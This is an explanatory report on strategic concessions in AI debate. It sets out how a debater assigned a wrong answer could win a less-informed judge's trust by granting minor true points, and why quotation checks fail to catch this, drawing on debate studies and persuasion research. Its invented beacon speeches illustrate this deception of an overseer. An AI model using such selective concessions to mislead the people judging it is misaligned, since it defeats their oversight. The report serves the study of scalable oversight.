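# Strategic concession and two-sided arguments as credibility tactics in AI debate

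## What is a strategic concession, and where does it arise in AI debate?

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is correct. In a strategic concession, a debater admits that a point for the other side is true but keeps defending its own answer. It chooses a point where the trust it gains from the judge outweighs the evidence it gives up. The worry is that a debater with the wrong answer can do this as easily as one with the right answer.

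### How a debate runs

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings of their answers. That method breaks down when the rater cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to help the rater by having a second AI system look for the flaws. Their game goes like this:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
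3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". After training, a user can take the answer and skip the rest of the debate.

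The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, two well-trained debaters will both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie would let the opponent win easily. They treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how refutation is meant to work. Suppose a debater gives a false total for the primes below some enormous number. The debater then splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, with the two adding up to the total. At least one count must be false, and the opponent picks it out. They repeat this with the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a hundred-digit number, this takes about 330 rounds. Irving and colleagues prove that debates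 of this general kind, with perfect play and a suitable judge, can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger than what such a judge could handle alone.

Concessions are frequent and harmless in the prime-counting game. Each time the opponent disputes the count for one half of the range, it in effect concedes the count for the other half. This earns the opponent no credit, because the verdict depends on a single check at the end and not on the judge's opinion of the debaters.

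Ordinary language seldom offers a check like that. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They took this arrangement from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and the experimenters assigned one answer to each debater. One side therefore had to defend a falsehood, whatever answer the underlying model would have chosen itself. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" refer only to these assigned sides. The debaters wrote for three rounds, with up to 150 words each per round, and then the judge chose an answer. A quotation tool marked any quote that matched the story word for word, and the judge had instructions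 to trust only marked quotes. The judge still had to decide whether those quotes supported the answer, because the tool confirmed only that the words were in the story.

Rhetoric matters in AI debate because debaters are rewarded for winning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) describes the purpose of debate as producing a training signal for a strong system from a weaker judge's verdicts. Training on those verdicts reinforces whatever influenced them. If judges favor debaters who concede a point or two, debaters will learn to concede points, even if no system has planned to deceive anyone. Such a concession is strategic in the sense that it helps the debater win.

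### Consultancy

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. They run each question once for each answer, so the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. Kenton and colleagues see this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the rater cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They also tested versions in which the AI system chooses which answer to defend. In those versions, a consultant may defend a wrong answer because the model got the question wrong.

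A debater who concedes a minor point faces an opponent who can tell the judge how minor it is, but a consultant does not. Khan and colleagues found that judges reached more correct verdicts with debate than with consultancy.

### The beacon: a worked example

In an invented story, four people run a weather station on a frozen moon. On the night a supply ship is due, there is a violent storm, the landing beacon goes dark, and the ship flies on. Marta, the engineer, has switched the beacon off because the ship is carrying her replacement and she wants to stay. In the morning the cook finds the switch turned to "off", and the lamp lights as soon as he turns it back.

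The judge has not read any of this. The question is why the beacon went dark. The honest debater defends the answer "Marta switched it off", and the dishonest debater defends "the storm put it out". Here is a speech the dishonest debater might give:

> The storm put the beacon out. The wind tore panels off the station roof that night, and according to the story, "the wind took the mast lights one by one". The beacon stood on that mast.

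In this example, every detail in the speech is true except the first sentence. The quote is real, and the tool would mark it as verified, but it is about the mast lights, which ran on a different circuit from the beacon.

Researchers on persuasion call this a one-sided message: it gives only the reasons for its conclusion. They call a message that also brings up the opposing case two-sided, but O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, argues that this label lumps together two very different things. Some speakers mention the opposing considerations and leave them unanswered, which makes the message nonrefutational. The dishonest debater could open that way and then go on with the speech above, word for word:

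> Marta did have a key to the beacon room, and she had quarrelled with the supply ship's captain over the radio a week before. I accept both points.

Or the debater could answer the points as it raises them, which makes the message refutational:

> Marta did have a key to the beacon room, but so did the other three members of the crew. She had quarrelled with the supply ship's captain over the radio a week before, but only about a late parcel of spare parts, which is hardly a reason to black out a beacon.

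Both openings grant the same two facts, which are true in the story. The refutational opening attacks the step from those facts to Marta's guilt. A debater can also refute without conceding anything, by denying a fact. But it would be false to deny that Marta had a key, and the honest debater could quote the passage that mentions the key, so granting it is safer.

O'Keefe reports that, on average, refutational messages persuade slightly better than one-sided ones and nonrefutational messages slightly worse. These averages cover all kinds of opposing arguments, including damaging ones. The debater in the beacon story, however, can choose which points to concede, and it conceded the key that everybody had and the squabble over spare parts but left out the switch.

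### Concession, acknowledgement and capitulation

In this report, a speaker makes a concession by granting a particular point while keeping their conclusion, as in "I accept that Marta had a key." The dictionary entry *Concession*, from the French language laboratory ICAR, similarly defines it as recognising some validity in the opponent's view while upholding one's own, and adds that people value it in everyday discussion as a sign of openness.

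A debater who says "I can see why suspicion falls on Marta" concedes nothing. The remark is an acknowledgement, a courtesy that would fit a debate about any suspect, though it may still make the debater sound fair-minded.

A debater that says "On reflection, Marta did switch it off" has capitulated, because it has given up its assigned answer. It would lose at once in the game that Irving and colleagues describe. In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. If one proposes Alaska, the other proposes Bali, and the first then switches to Hawaii, the debater who said Bali should win.

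The word "concession" is often used for all of these moves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) sorted the tactics in 3,563 persuasive conversations into fourteen categories. Their "concession" category covers capitulation, in which the persuader gave up or changed its mind. Their "acknowledge" category covers phrases such as "that's a common thought", said before a correction. No category singles out granting a specific fact while holding on to the conclusion. Their finding that persuaders rarely succeeded after conceding therefore has no bearing on whether strategic concessions work.

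*Argument Collapse* (2026), which labels the paragraphs of opinion essays, uses "concession" in the opposite sense, to mean granting that an opposing concern has real force or partial truth, often just before a rebuttal. Its examples include an admission that a reform would bring real short-term costs for rural hospitals, which is clearly a concession, and a remark that an emotional reflex is understandable, which is closer to an acknowledgement.

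Formal rules of dialogue most clearly distinguish conceding a point from conceding the debate. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), the software keeps a list of the propositions each speaker is committed to. A speaker who concedes a point adds it to the list and continues, but one who concedes the opponent's initial claim ends the dialogue and loses.

A list like this can't show whether the speaker ever weighed the point it granted. ICAR separates concessions that people negotiate from concessions that are only a matter of grammar, as in "certainly C, but A". A speaker can use the grammatical kind to accept an opponent's argument without having considered it. It still leaves the listener with the same impression as a negotiated concession, because the sentence implies that the speaker has already weighed the point.

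Lawyers have long argued about whether to volunteer such admissions. Stanchi (2008) explains in *Playing with Fire* that professional rules require American lawyers to disclose some damaging material but leave the rest to their judgement, so the choice is mostly strategic. One camp holds that volunteering a bad fact lets the lawyer frame it first and look candid. The other camp's doctrine, called sponsorship theory, holds that jurors expect an advocate to present the best case available, and so will assume that any bad fact the advocate volunteers is important. Stanchi also cites a 1972 survey in which 93 percent of lawyers in the District of Columbia said they would not disclose an adverse authority that the other side had failed to cite.

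### Why checking the facts does not help

Checking a debater's claims is the obvious defence against dishonesty, but it doesn't expose a strategic concession because the conceded points are true. Marta had a key and had quarrelled with the captain, and a quotation tool would confirm both. If anything, the check makes matters worse, since the judge now has two verified statements that count a little against the speaker's own side. The concession contains no lie, so it doesn't help that refuting a lie may well be easier than telling one. The debater misleads the judge by choosing which points to concede and suggesting that they are the best the other side has.

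Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who argue for correct verdicts still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, and can use that freedom to pursue some other aim. A debater with a wrong answer can use the same freedom. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had debaters argue about detective stories and told them to stick to the facts of the story. Rhetorical devices, none of them a concession, still moved verdicts towards the side that used them.

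Asking the judge to look for misleading statements as well as false ones makes the task harder. In the study by Jones and colleagues, two trained raters agreed fairly well on which conversations contained false statements, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.36 for misleading statements, a category that includes true but irrelevant facts.

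In the beacon case, the honest debater can counter the tactic by quoting the passage about the switch. A judge who reads that passage should decide against the storm, however candid its defender has seemed. The tactic is more likely to work when no single passage settles the question, or when the honest debater fails to find the one that does. Such failures occurred in the debates run by Khan and colleagues, where human judges' mistakes usually came from a weak case by the correct side, often with badly chosen quotes.

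The honest debater may also want to concede something. Its best speech might well be this one:

> The storm did tear panels off the roof and put out the mast lights. But in the morning the cook found the beacon's switch set to "off", and the lamp lit as soon as he turned it back on.

This speech has the same structure as the dishonest debater's refutational speech. Both grant two true points, answer them, and keep their conclusion. A judge who had learned to distrust that structure would distrust this speech too. An honest debater who dropped the first sentence to avoid suspicion would tell the judge less about what happened that night.

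## How much more persuasive is a message that deals with the other side?

Research on this question goes back to an experiment in the US Army in April 1945. The Army worried that soldiers expected too quick an end to the war, and wanted to convince them that defeating Japan would take a long time. The people who made its orientation programs disagreed about whether to mention the reasons for optimism. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, who were studying these programs for the War Department, tried both approaches. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints their 1949 account.

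### The wartime experiment

Hovland and colleagues used two recorded radio talks, both concluding that the war with Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided talk ran about fifteen minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the strength of the army that American troops had yet to meet, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided talk contained all of this plus four minutes on American advantages, such as naval victories, Japan's shipping losses and the growing air war. The commentator conceded these advantages but argued that the war would be long in spite of them.

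The researchers first surveyed eight companies of trainees. A week later, one platoon from each company heard the one-sided talk, another heard the two-sided talk, and a third heard neither. All three groups then estimated the length of the war again, in a questionnaire disguised as a request for feedback. The analysis covers the 625 men who answered both times.

To measure the effect of a talk, the researchers took the percentage of men who raised their estimate by half a year or more and subtracted the percentage who lowered it by as much. They then subtracted the same figure for the men who had heard no talk. Over the whole audience, the two talks did about equally well, but the results varied between groups:

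| Schooling and first estimate | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Finished high school, expected a short war | 30 | 44 |
| Finished high school, expected a long war | 39 | 54 |
| Did not finish, expected a short war | 44 | 51 |
| Did not finish, expected a long war | 64 | −3 |

Hovland and colleagues concluded that the best approach depends on what the audience already thinks. The two-sided talk scored 48 to the one-sided talk's 36 among men who had expected a short war, and so disagreed with the talks beforehand, but 23 to 52 among men who already agreed. Education also seemed to matter, with the two-sided talk doing better among high-school graduates and worse among the rest.

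Both reversals come from the bottom row of the table. The two-sided talk did better in every other group, even among graduates who already agreed with it. Only about a quarter of the men had expected a long war, so the bottom row includes roughly thirty men per talk. Hovland and colleagues calculated that chance would produce such a large gap less than one time in a hundred. Still, one small group's reaction to one pair of talks is weak support for a general rule about audiences.

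Another of their results is more relevant to strategic concessions. Neither talk mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could not take a position on it. The possibility was in the news because the Soviet government had announced less than a week earlier that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan. When asked what important facts the talk had left out, 23 percent of those who heard the two-sided talk wrote in Soviet help, compared with 13 percent of those who heard the one-sided talk.

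The omission hurt the two-sided talk most among men who expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of Soviet help. Only 37 percent of them said it did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53 percent for the one-sided talk. Among men who expected a short war without much Soviet help, the two-sided talk scored slightly higher, at 61 percent to 56. Its advantage in changing opinions was also smaller among the men counting on Soviet help, at 7 points instead of 16. Hovland and colleagues inferred that a speaker who appears to cover both sides must include every important opposing argument the audience knows about, or the attempt may "boomerang".

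The dishonest debater in the beacon story takes this risk when it concedes the key and the quarrel but leaves out the switch. The soldiers, however, noticed what the talk left out because they followed the news. A judge who has not read the story will notice the omission only if the honest debater brings up the switch.

Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, reports that Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky (1955) found that a message loses force if it leaves out well-known facts on the other side, but also if it brings up ones the audience had not heard before. A debater who concedes something the judge would otherwise never learn may therefore weaken their own case.

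The other experiment, by Lumsdaine and Janis (1953), added a reply. Subjects heard either a one-sided or a two-sided talk arguing that the Soviet Union would not be able to make atomic bombs for many years. A week later, half of them heard a counterargument that expanded on the opposing points in the two-sided talk and added new ones. Among people who heard no counterargument, the two talks were equally persuasive. Among those who did, the counterargument was less effective on people who had heard the two-sided talk. Debate resembles the version with a reply, since the opponent always gets to answer, and consultancy resembles the version without one.

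### Averages over many experiments

Later researchers had enough experiments for meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies to estimate an average effect. Allen's *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (1991) found that two-sided messages persuaded better than one-sided ones if they answered the opposing arguments (refutational messages) and worse if they did not (nonrefutational messages). The results did not fit the idea that the audience's initial view decides which message works better.

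*Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990) reports the same ranking from an experiment with 17 messages. The wartime experiment used only two talks, so its result might have come from some peculiarity of those talks. That is less likely with 17 messages.

O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis in 1999 and again found that the audience's initial view and education made little difference. The wartime claim about initial views has therefore fared badly. O'Keefe gives the average effects as correlations in *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*:

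- Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with r = 0.08 across 42 studies.
- Nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with r = −0.05 across 65 studies.

A correlation of 0 would mean that the type of message made no difference, and a correlation of 1 would mean that it fully determined the outcome. Suppose 100 people hear a refutational message, another 100 hear a one-sided message, and exactly half of the 200 change their minds. Because the groups are equal and the split is even, the correlation equals the difference between the two success rates. A correlation of 0.08 therefore means that the refutational message persuades 54 people and the one-sided message 46, a gap of 8 percentage points. By the same conversion, a nonrefutational message persuades about 47 or 48 people and a one-sided message 52 or 53.

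The figures of 54 and 46 hold only if half the listeners change their minds. If only one in ten does, the same correlation corresponds to a gap of about 5 points. Persuasion experiments also often measure shifts in attitude instead of counting converts, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

Neither of O'Keefe's averages measures the effect of conceding a point. The average of 0.08 covers both refutations that grant the facts and refutations that deny them, so it can't show how much of the gain in persuasion comes from conceding.

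### Credibility without persuasion

If concessions work by winning trust, they should raise ratings of the speaker's credibility. O'Keefe analyzed credibility separately from persuasion, and advertisements separately from other messages. This is how two-sided messages compared with one-sided ones:

| Type of two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational, not advertising | Higher | Higher |
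| Nonrefutational, not advertising | No significant difference | Lower |
| Refutational, advertising (few studies) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Nonrefutational, advertising | Higher | No significant difference |

In the last row, advertisers who admit a drawback and leave it unanswered seem more credible but are no more persuasive. This may be because the drawback puts off about as many buyers as the extra trust attracts. Someone making a strategic concession tries to avoid this trade-off by admitting a drawback that hardly anyone minds. The advertising average doesn't show whether that works, because it doesn't separate trivial drawbacks from serious ones.

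Outside advertising, mentioning an opposing argument without answering it did not significantly increase credibility and made the message less persuasive. This counts against the idea that any admission earns trust. Advertising may differ because people expect advertisers to hide faults. Judges in AI debate have a similar reason for suspicion, since they know each debater will defend its answer whether or not it is true. If suspicion explains the difference, the advertising results may be the better guide to how judges respond to an unexpected admission.

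Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis covers only two-sided advertising, but it is hard to combine with the other evidence. O'Keefe and Hoeken left it out of their 2021 review, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, because it included several results from the same participants, such as two measures of attitude.

### Why the advantage may reverse in the next case

An average of 0.08 could come from an advantage that appears nearly every time, or from effects that are large in some cases and negative in others. To find out which, O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The studies covered 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to use humor or whether to tell a story.

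For each choice, they report a 95 percent confidence interval, which is the plausible range for the average effect, and a 95 percent prediction interval, which is the plausible range for the effect in the next similar study. Adding more studies narrows the confidence interval, but the prediction interval stays wide if the effect really differs from one message or audience to another.

O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled 107 results from 20,111 participants to compare two-sided messages with one-sided ones. They found almost no average difference in persuasiveness, with a correlation of −0.002 (confidence interval −0.035 to 0.030). But the prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new comparison, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. At the ends of that range, a two-sided message might persuade 36 people per hundred while a one-sided message persuades 64, or the reverse.

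The average is close to zero because it combines refutational and nonrefutational messages, which have opposite effects. Combining them also widens the prediction interval slightly. O'Keefe's two averages are only 0.13 apart, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the effects. If both types of message vary equally, the prediction interval for refutational messages alone would run from roughly −0.17 to 0.33. The one-sided message would then do better in about one case in four, even though the refutational message does better on average.

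Knowing more about the situation seldom removes the uncertainty. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated 93 averages for narrower conditions, such as a particular kind of audience or content, and in 90 of them the prediction interval still included both positive and negative effects. They acknowledge that researchers may not yet have studied the conditions that matter. *Testing a model of message sidedness* does report consistent effects across its 17 messages, but those messages all come from a single project, whereas the 107 results come from many.

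Small, variable effects also make any single experiment, even a striking one, weak evidence for or against concessions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, researchers need about 780 participants, but the median study in the review had 161. O'Keefe and Hoeken add that the averages may be too high, because studies that find little effect are less likely to end up in a review.

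Because this advantage is so erratic, it is of limited use to a human speaker, who has to decide whether to concede before knowing how the audience will react. A trained AI debater may be able to use it better, because over many debates it could learn to concede in the kinds of cases where conceding helps and stay one-sided in the others. It could then gain more than people do on average when they use the same approach every time.

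### Concessions on ChangeMyView

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the speaker would admit. Two studies of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum looked at concessions that people chose to make. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a mark called a delta to any reply that changes their mind. Both studies used the same collection of discussions, which Tan and colleagues released in 2016, but they reached opposite results.

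Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, found that concessions made no clear difference. They compared challengers' comments that had won a delta with similar comments from the same discussions that had not. In a concession, a challenger accepts a point someone else has already made and then disagrees, as in "You have noble goals, but there are very real downsides". To find concessions, they collected sentences containing "but", "though", "however" or "while". An expert judged 1,000 of these sentences, and crowd workers judged two further samples of 1,220 each.

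In the expert's sample, 99 concessions came from winning comments and 130 from losing ones. In the crowd workers' samples, the counts were 78 from winning comments and 101 from losing ones in one, and 85 and 83 in the other. These counts alone don't show that conceding does harm, because the losing comments also contained more of the four words. Winning comments contained 42 percent of all uses of those words and 45 percent of the concessions, so winners and losers conceded at about the same rate.

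Musi and colleagues suggest that concessions have become routine on a forum whose rules require civility, so posters give no credit for them. Poor labels could also have hidden a real difference, since the crowd workers' agreement was only 0.31 in one sample and 0.22 in the other, where 1 would be perfect.

The same researchers then ran their concession-detecting software on comments from Yahoo News. Among comments with at least one of the four words, it found concessions in 49 percent of those that annotators had labelled persuasive and 33 percent of the rest. The annotators used that label for any comment with persuasive language or an intent to persuade, whether or not it had changed anyone's mind, so the difference may only mean that people who want to persuade concede more often.

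Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, found a much more favorable result for concessions. They had a language model label each reply for ten strategies, then used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to see which strategies were associated with a delta. "Conceding and compromising" had the largest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by building empathy (+0.39). Challenging the other person's assumptions had a negative coefficient (−0.37).

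Their category is broader than the one Musi and colleagues used, since it includes offering compromises and finding common ground. It also includes substantial concessions. *Change My View*, a shorter paper on the same study, gives the example of a poster who would rather have a well-paid job they dislike than a badly paid one they enjoy. The successful challenger first agreed that more money makes people happier up to a point, then argued that it matters less once they are comfortable. This grants the core of the poster's view, whereas a strategic concession would usually grant a less central point.

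The +0.86 may also reflect concessions by the original poster, who writes replies too. Freeborn and colleagues do not say whether they excluded those replies. A poster about to award a delta may well write "fair point, I hadn't thought of that", which a language model could easily label as conceding. If the data include such replies, the coefficient partly measures people announcing that they have changed their minds. Musi and colleagues avoided this problem by using only challengers' comments.

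The form of the regression makes the number harder still to interpret. Freeborn and colleagues had a language model read the first part of each discussion and estimate the probability, *p*, that it would end in a delta. The regression behind the +0.86 includes the product of *p* and each strategy, which allows a strategy to work better in some discussions than in others. In the usual form of such a model, the effect of conceding is:

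change in the log-odds of a delta = *b* + *c* × *p*

The odds of a delta are the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one, and the log-odds are their logarithm. If +0.86 is the value of *b*, conceding multiplies the odds by about 2.4 in a discussion where *p*, the language model's estimated chance of a delta, is zero. In any other discussion, the effect also depends on *c*, but Freeborn and colleagues list only one coefficient for each strategy. If +0.86 is instead the value of *c*, it is how much the effect on the log-odds grows as *p* rises from 0 to 1. Either way, +0.86 is not the average effect of conceding.

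Neither study can show that concessions cause people to change their minds, because the challengers chose whether to concede. Challengers who concede may also read more carefully and argue better. Posters who seem open-minded may attract more concessions and award more deltas. Musi and colleagues reduce that second problem by comparing comments from the same discussion, but the challengers still differ. In the shorter paper, Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet controlled for reply length, place in the discussion or topic. A direct test would show some people a reply with its concession and others the same reply without it.

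Such a test on the forum would still differ from AI debate in who receives the concession. On ChangeMyView, challengers concede points to the person they are trying to persuade, who may warm to them for saying that he or she is partly right. In an AI debate, a debater concedes points to the opponent but has to persuade a judge, who starts with no answer to defend. The concession therefore has to win the judge over in some other way, such as by making the debater look fair.

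## Why does admitting a weakness make a speaker more believable?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why admitting a weakness might persuade a listener who isn't already committed to an answer. They differ on which weaknesses a speaker should admit, whether the speaker has to rebut them, and whether the listener's trust plays any role.

### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners expect people to argue for whatever suits them. If someone argues for the opposite, self-interest can't be the reason, so the listener may conclude that the speaker is going by the facts. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, in which a criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement.

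*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment in which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested this idea. Participants read about a town whose main company could either overhaul its waste disposal, at some financial risk, or change it gradually and perhaps ruin the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of the overhaul. Some participants learned that he used to have ties to industry, and others to environmental groups. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. The speech was more persuasive when his past or his audience gave him a reason to say the opposite.

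When participants knew that the candidate's speech matched his past, they thought he was sincere but suspected that his background had distorted his view of the facts. When they knew that it matched what his audience wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere. The suspicion of insincerity is more relevant to AI debate, where a debater has to defend its answer whatever it believes.

Wood then ran a similar experiment with 288 students. They read an interview in which a student called Jim spoke for or against unlimited free speech, and another in which he discussed whether to restrict pornography on campus. Readers thought Jim less biased when his view on pornography clashed with his principles than when it fitted them, and their own opinions moved further towards his. But the effect was modest, and neither group's change of opinion differed reliably from that of readers who knew nothing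 about Jim's principles.

In these experiments, the speaker's whole conclusion is surprising. A debater who makes a concession still argues for the expected conclusion, and only the conceded point is surprising. Strictly speaking, the theory gives the judge a reason to believe only that point. If the dishonest debater in the beacon story grants that Marta had a key, the judge should become surer that she had one, which if anything helps the honest debater. A strategic concession works only if it also makes the judge trust the speaker's other claims, so that the judge thinks a debater who is candid about the key is probably candid about the storm too.

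On this explanation, the speaker doesn't have to answer the admitted point. An answer might even spoil the effect, because a debater who explains the point away is arguing its own side again. Yet O'Keefe found that unanswered admissions raised credibility only in advertising. Stanchi suggests a reason. On political and social questions, people expect a real expert to be able to answer objections, so a speaker who raises one and doesn't answer it seems to know less. In advertising, people discount the answer because it comes from someone with something to sell. An unanswered admission could therefore make a speaker seem both more honest and less knowledgeable.

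### Answering an objection in advance

The psychologist William McGuire studied an explanation that doesn't depend on trust. He compared persuasion to infection, reasoning that someone who has already heard a weak version of an objection and a reply to it should be better able to resist a strong version later. Researchers call this inoculation.

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961), 168 students read messages defending health beliefs that nearly everyone accepted, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some messages gave reasons for the belief, and others stated two objections to it and refuted them. The students also read a strong attack on the belief, which used either the objections they had seen refuted or new ones. The order of the attack and defense made little difference, so McGuire combined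 the results.

Agreement with the beliefs averaged 12.4 on a 15-point scale among students who had read nothing about them, and 9.9 among those who had read only an attack. With a defense as well, the averages were:

| Defense | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation only | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Supporting reasons only | Not applicable | 10.5 |
| Both | 11.9 | 11.5 |

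Refutation alone gave almost complete protection against the objections it answered and none against new ones. In the beacon debate, the dishonest debater can prepare the judge for objections about the key and the quarrel, but the honest debater will bring up the switch, which is a new objection.

In the bottom row, students who read both kinds of defense held on to their beliefs fairly well, even against new objections. This is more encouraging for the dishonest debater, whose speech also gives reasons to blame the storm. However, these students had read twice as much in favor of the belief, which may account for part of the difference.

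In two earlier experiments, refutation alone protected people against new objections. The attack in those experiments came two days or a week after the defense, and McGuire suspected that people had used the time to think of more support for their beliefs. A judge who reads a debate in one sitting has little time to do that.

McGuire chose beliefs that students had probably never heard anyone question, and he warned that the results might not apply to controversial ones. Stanchi reports that later researchers also found inoculation on controversial topics, but the effect was weaker. In political campaigns, it worked best on people with strong party loyalties. A judge starts an AI debate with no belief to protect, so inoculation should do little at first. It could matter more in later rounds, once the judge leans towards one side.

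Inoculation only works if the speaker answers the objection, since otherwise the speaker has given the listener part of the opponent's case. A speaker can inoculate listeners just as well by denying the objection as by conceding it, if the denial holds up.

### Making the merits stand out

A small flaw can also make people think better of the thing that has it. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala call this the blemishing effect (*When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, 2012). They propose that people who aren't thinking hard form an impression from the first things they learn. If those things are good, a minor flaw learned afterward makes people look back at the merits, which then seem even better.

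In one experiment, 141 people read about a pair of hiking boots. The descriptions were the same except that some said the boots came in "many colors" and others said "only two colors." Half the participants also had to keep track of how often they looked away from the screen, which left them less attention for the boots. These distracted readers rated their interest in buying the boots at 4.3 out of 7 when the color choice was limited and 3.3 when it wasn't. Among readers who could concentrate, the limited choice lowered interest from 4.2 to 3.4.

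The researchers found the same pattern when they sold chocolate bars to 235 students on a university campus. Students about to sit an exam bought an average of 0.41 bars each if the seller pointed out that the bar was slightly broken, and 0.21 if it was intact. Students who were just walking around bought 0.25 if the bar was broken and 0.43 if it was intact.

A further experiment varied whether participants read about the boots' merits before or after seeing a picture that showed a damaged shoe box. On a scale from −3 to 3, distracted participants rated the boots 2.2 if they saw the damaged box last and 1.5 if they saw it first. They also rated the merits themselves, such as the sole and the padding, higher when the damaged box came last. The order made no difference to participants who could concentrate.

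A debater who wanted to use this effect would make its case first, then mention a trivial flaw without rebutting it. The dishonest debater in the beacon example gets this order wrong by opening its speeches with the key and the quarrel. If the judge is concentrating, even a well-placed flaw should hurt the debater's case.

It is also unclear whether the effect carries over from shopping to questions of fact. Ein-Gar and colleagues asked people how much they liked a product or wanted to buy it, not whether a claim about it was true. Offering boots in only two colors doesn't make the sole worse, but a weakness in an argument can be a reason to doubt its conclusion.

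Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart, in *Positively useless*, offer a different explanation for a similar result. Adding an irrelevant review to a set of positive ones made people like the product more, but only if that review carried a negative rating, such as one star instead of five. The negative review made people feel that they had more complete information. A strategic concession could have the same effect on a judge, who may feel that they have heard the whole case against the storm after hearing only its weakest parts. The honest debater can correct that impression by mentioning the switch.

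### Seeming open-minded

An admission may also make a speaker seem receptive to other views. Listeners may then think better of the speaker and take more interest in the argument. Freeborn and colleagues found a link between empathy and deltas on ChangeMyView, which fits this explanation.

The advice in Northwestern University's *Conversational Receptiveness* suggests that a speaker can easily create this impression. It recommends phrases such as "I understand that…" and hedges such as "perhaps", which acknowledge a view without conceding any facts. If receptiveness is what wins trust, a debater could gain that trust by saying that it understands why suspicion falls on Marta, without conceding the key.

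The guide also advises people to use fewer negations and fewer explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore". It is hard to refute an objection that way, so if this explanation is right, admitting a weakness without rebutting it should work at least as well as admitting it and then rebutting it. But the guide aims to make the other person feel heard, and in a debate that person is the opponent, while the judge only observes.

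### Admissions in mock trials

Trials resemble AI debate more closely than advertisements do, because in a trial two opposing sides address someone who has to reach a verdict. Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when one side reveals damaging information about itself before its opponent does. *Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested this tactic on students acting as jurors.

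In the first of their two studies, students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial:

- The damaging evidence about the defendant never came up.
- The prosecutor brought it up.
- The defense lawyer brought it up, and the prosecutor then repeated it.

In the second study, 148 students heard one of three versions of a negligence case. Either the defendant's lawyer revealed damaging evidence about the plaintiff's main witness, the witness revealed it himself, or nobody mentioned it. In both studies, the evidence did significantly less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first. This was true in the assault trial even though the jurors who heard the evidence first from that side also heard it from the opposing lawyer.

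Williams and colleagues then used path analysis, a statistical method for checking whether correlations fit a proposed chain of causes. The results suggested that stealing thunder made the speaker more credible, which in turn affected the verdict. This supports the explanation based on trust, but not conclusively, because the researchers controlled who revealed the evidence and only measured credibility. Some jurors may have favored one side for another reason and rated its speaker more highly as a result.

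Williams told Purdue News that many lawyers instead assume the tactic works because it lets them put bad news in a positive light. A lawyer might admit that a client has an old conviction, then add that he has since turned his life around. If these lawyers are right, the tactic depends on that positive framing, whereas under the credibility explanation the admission could work without it.

Stealing thunder also differs from a strategic concession in what the speaker reveals. The mock jurors heard damaging evidence, and the speaker gained by being the one to reveal it. To steal thunder in the beacon debate, the dishonest debater would have to mention the switch. The key and the quarrel do so little damage that the debater gains little by revealing them first, and conceding them helps only if it makes the debater more credible about other things.

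### Careful and careless judges

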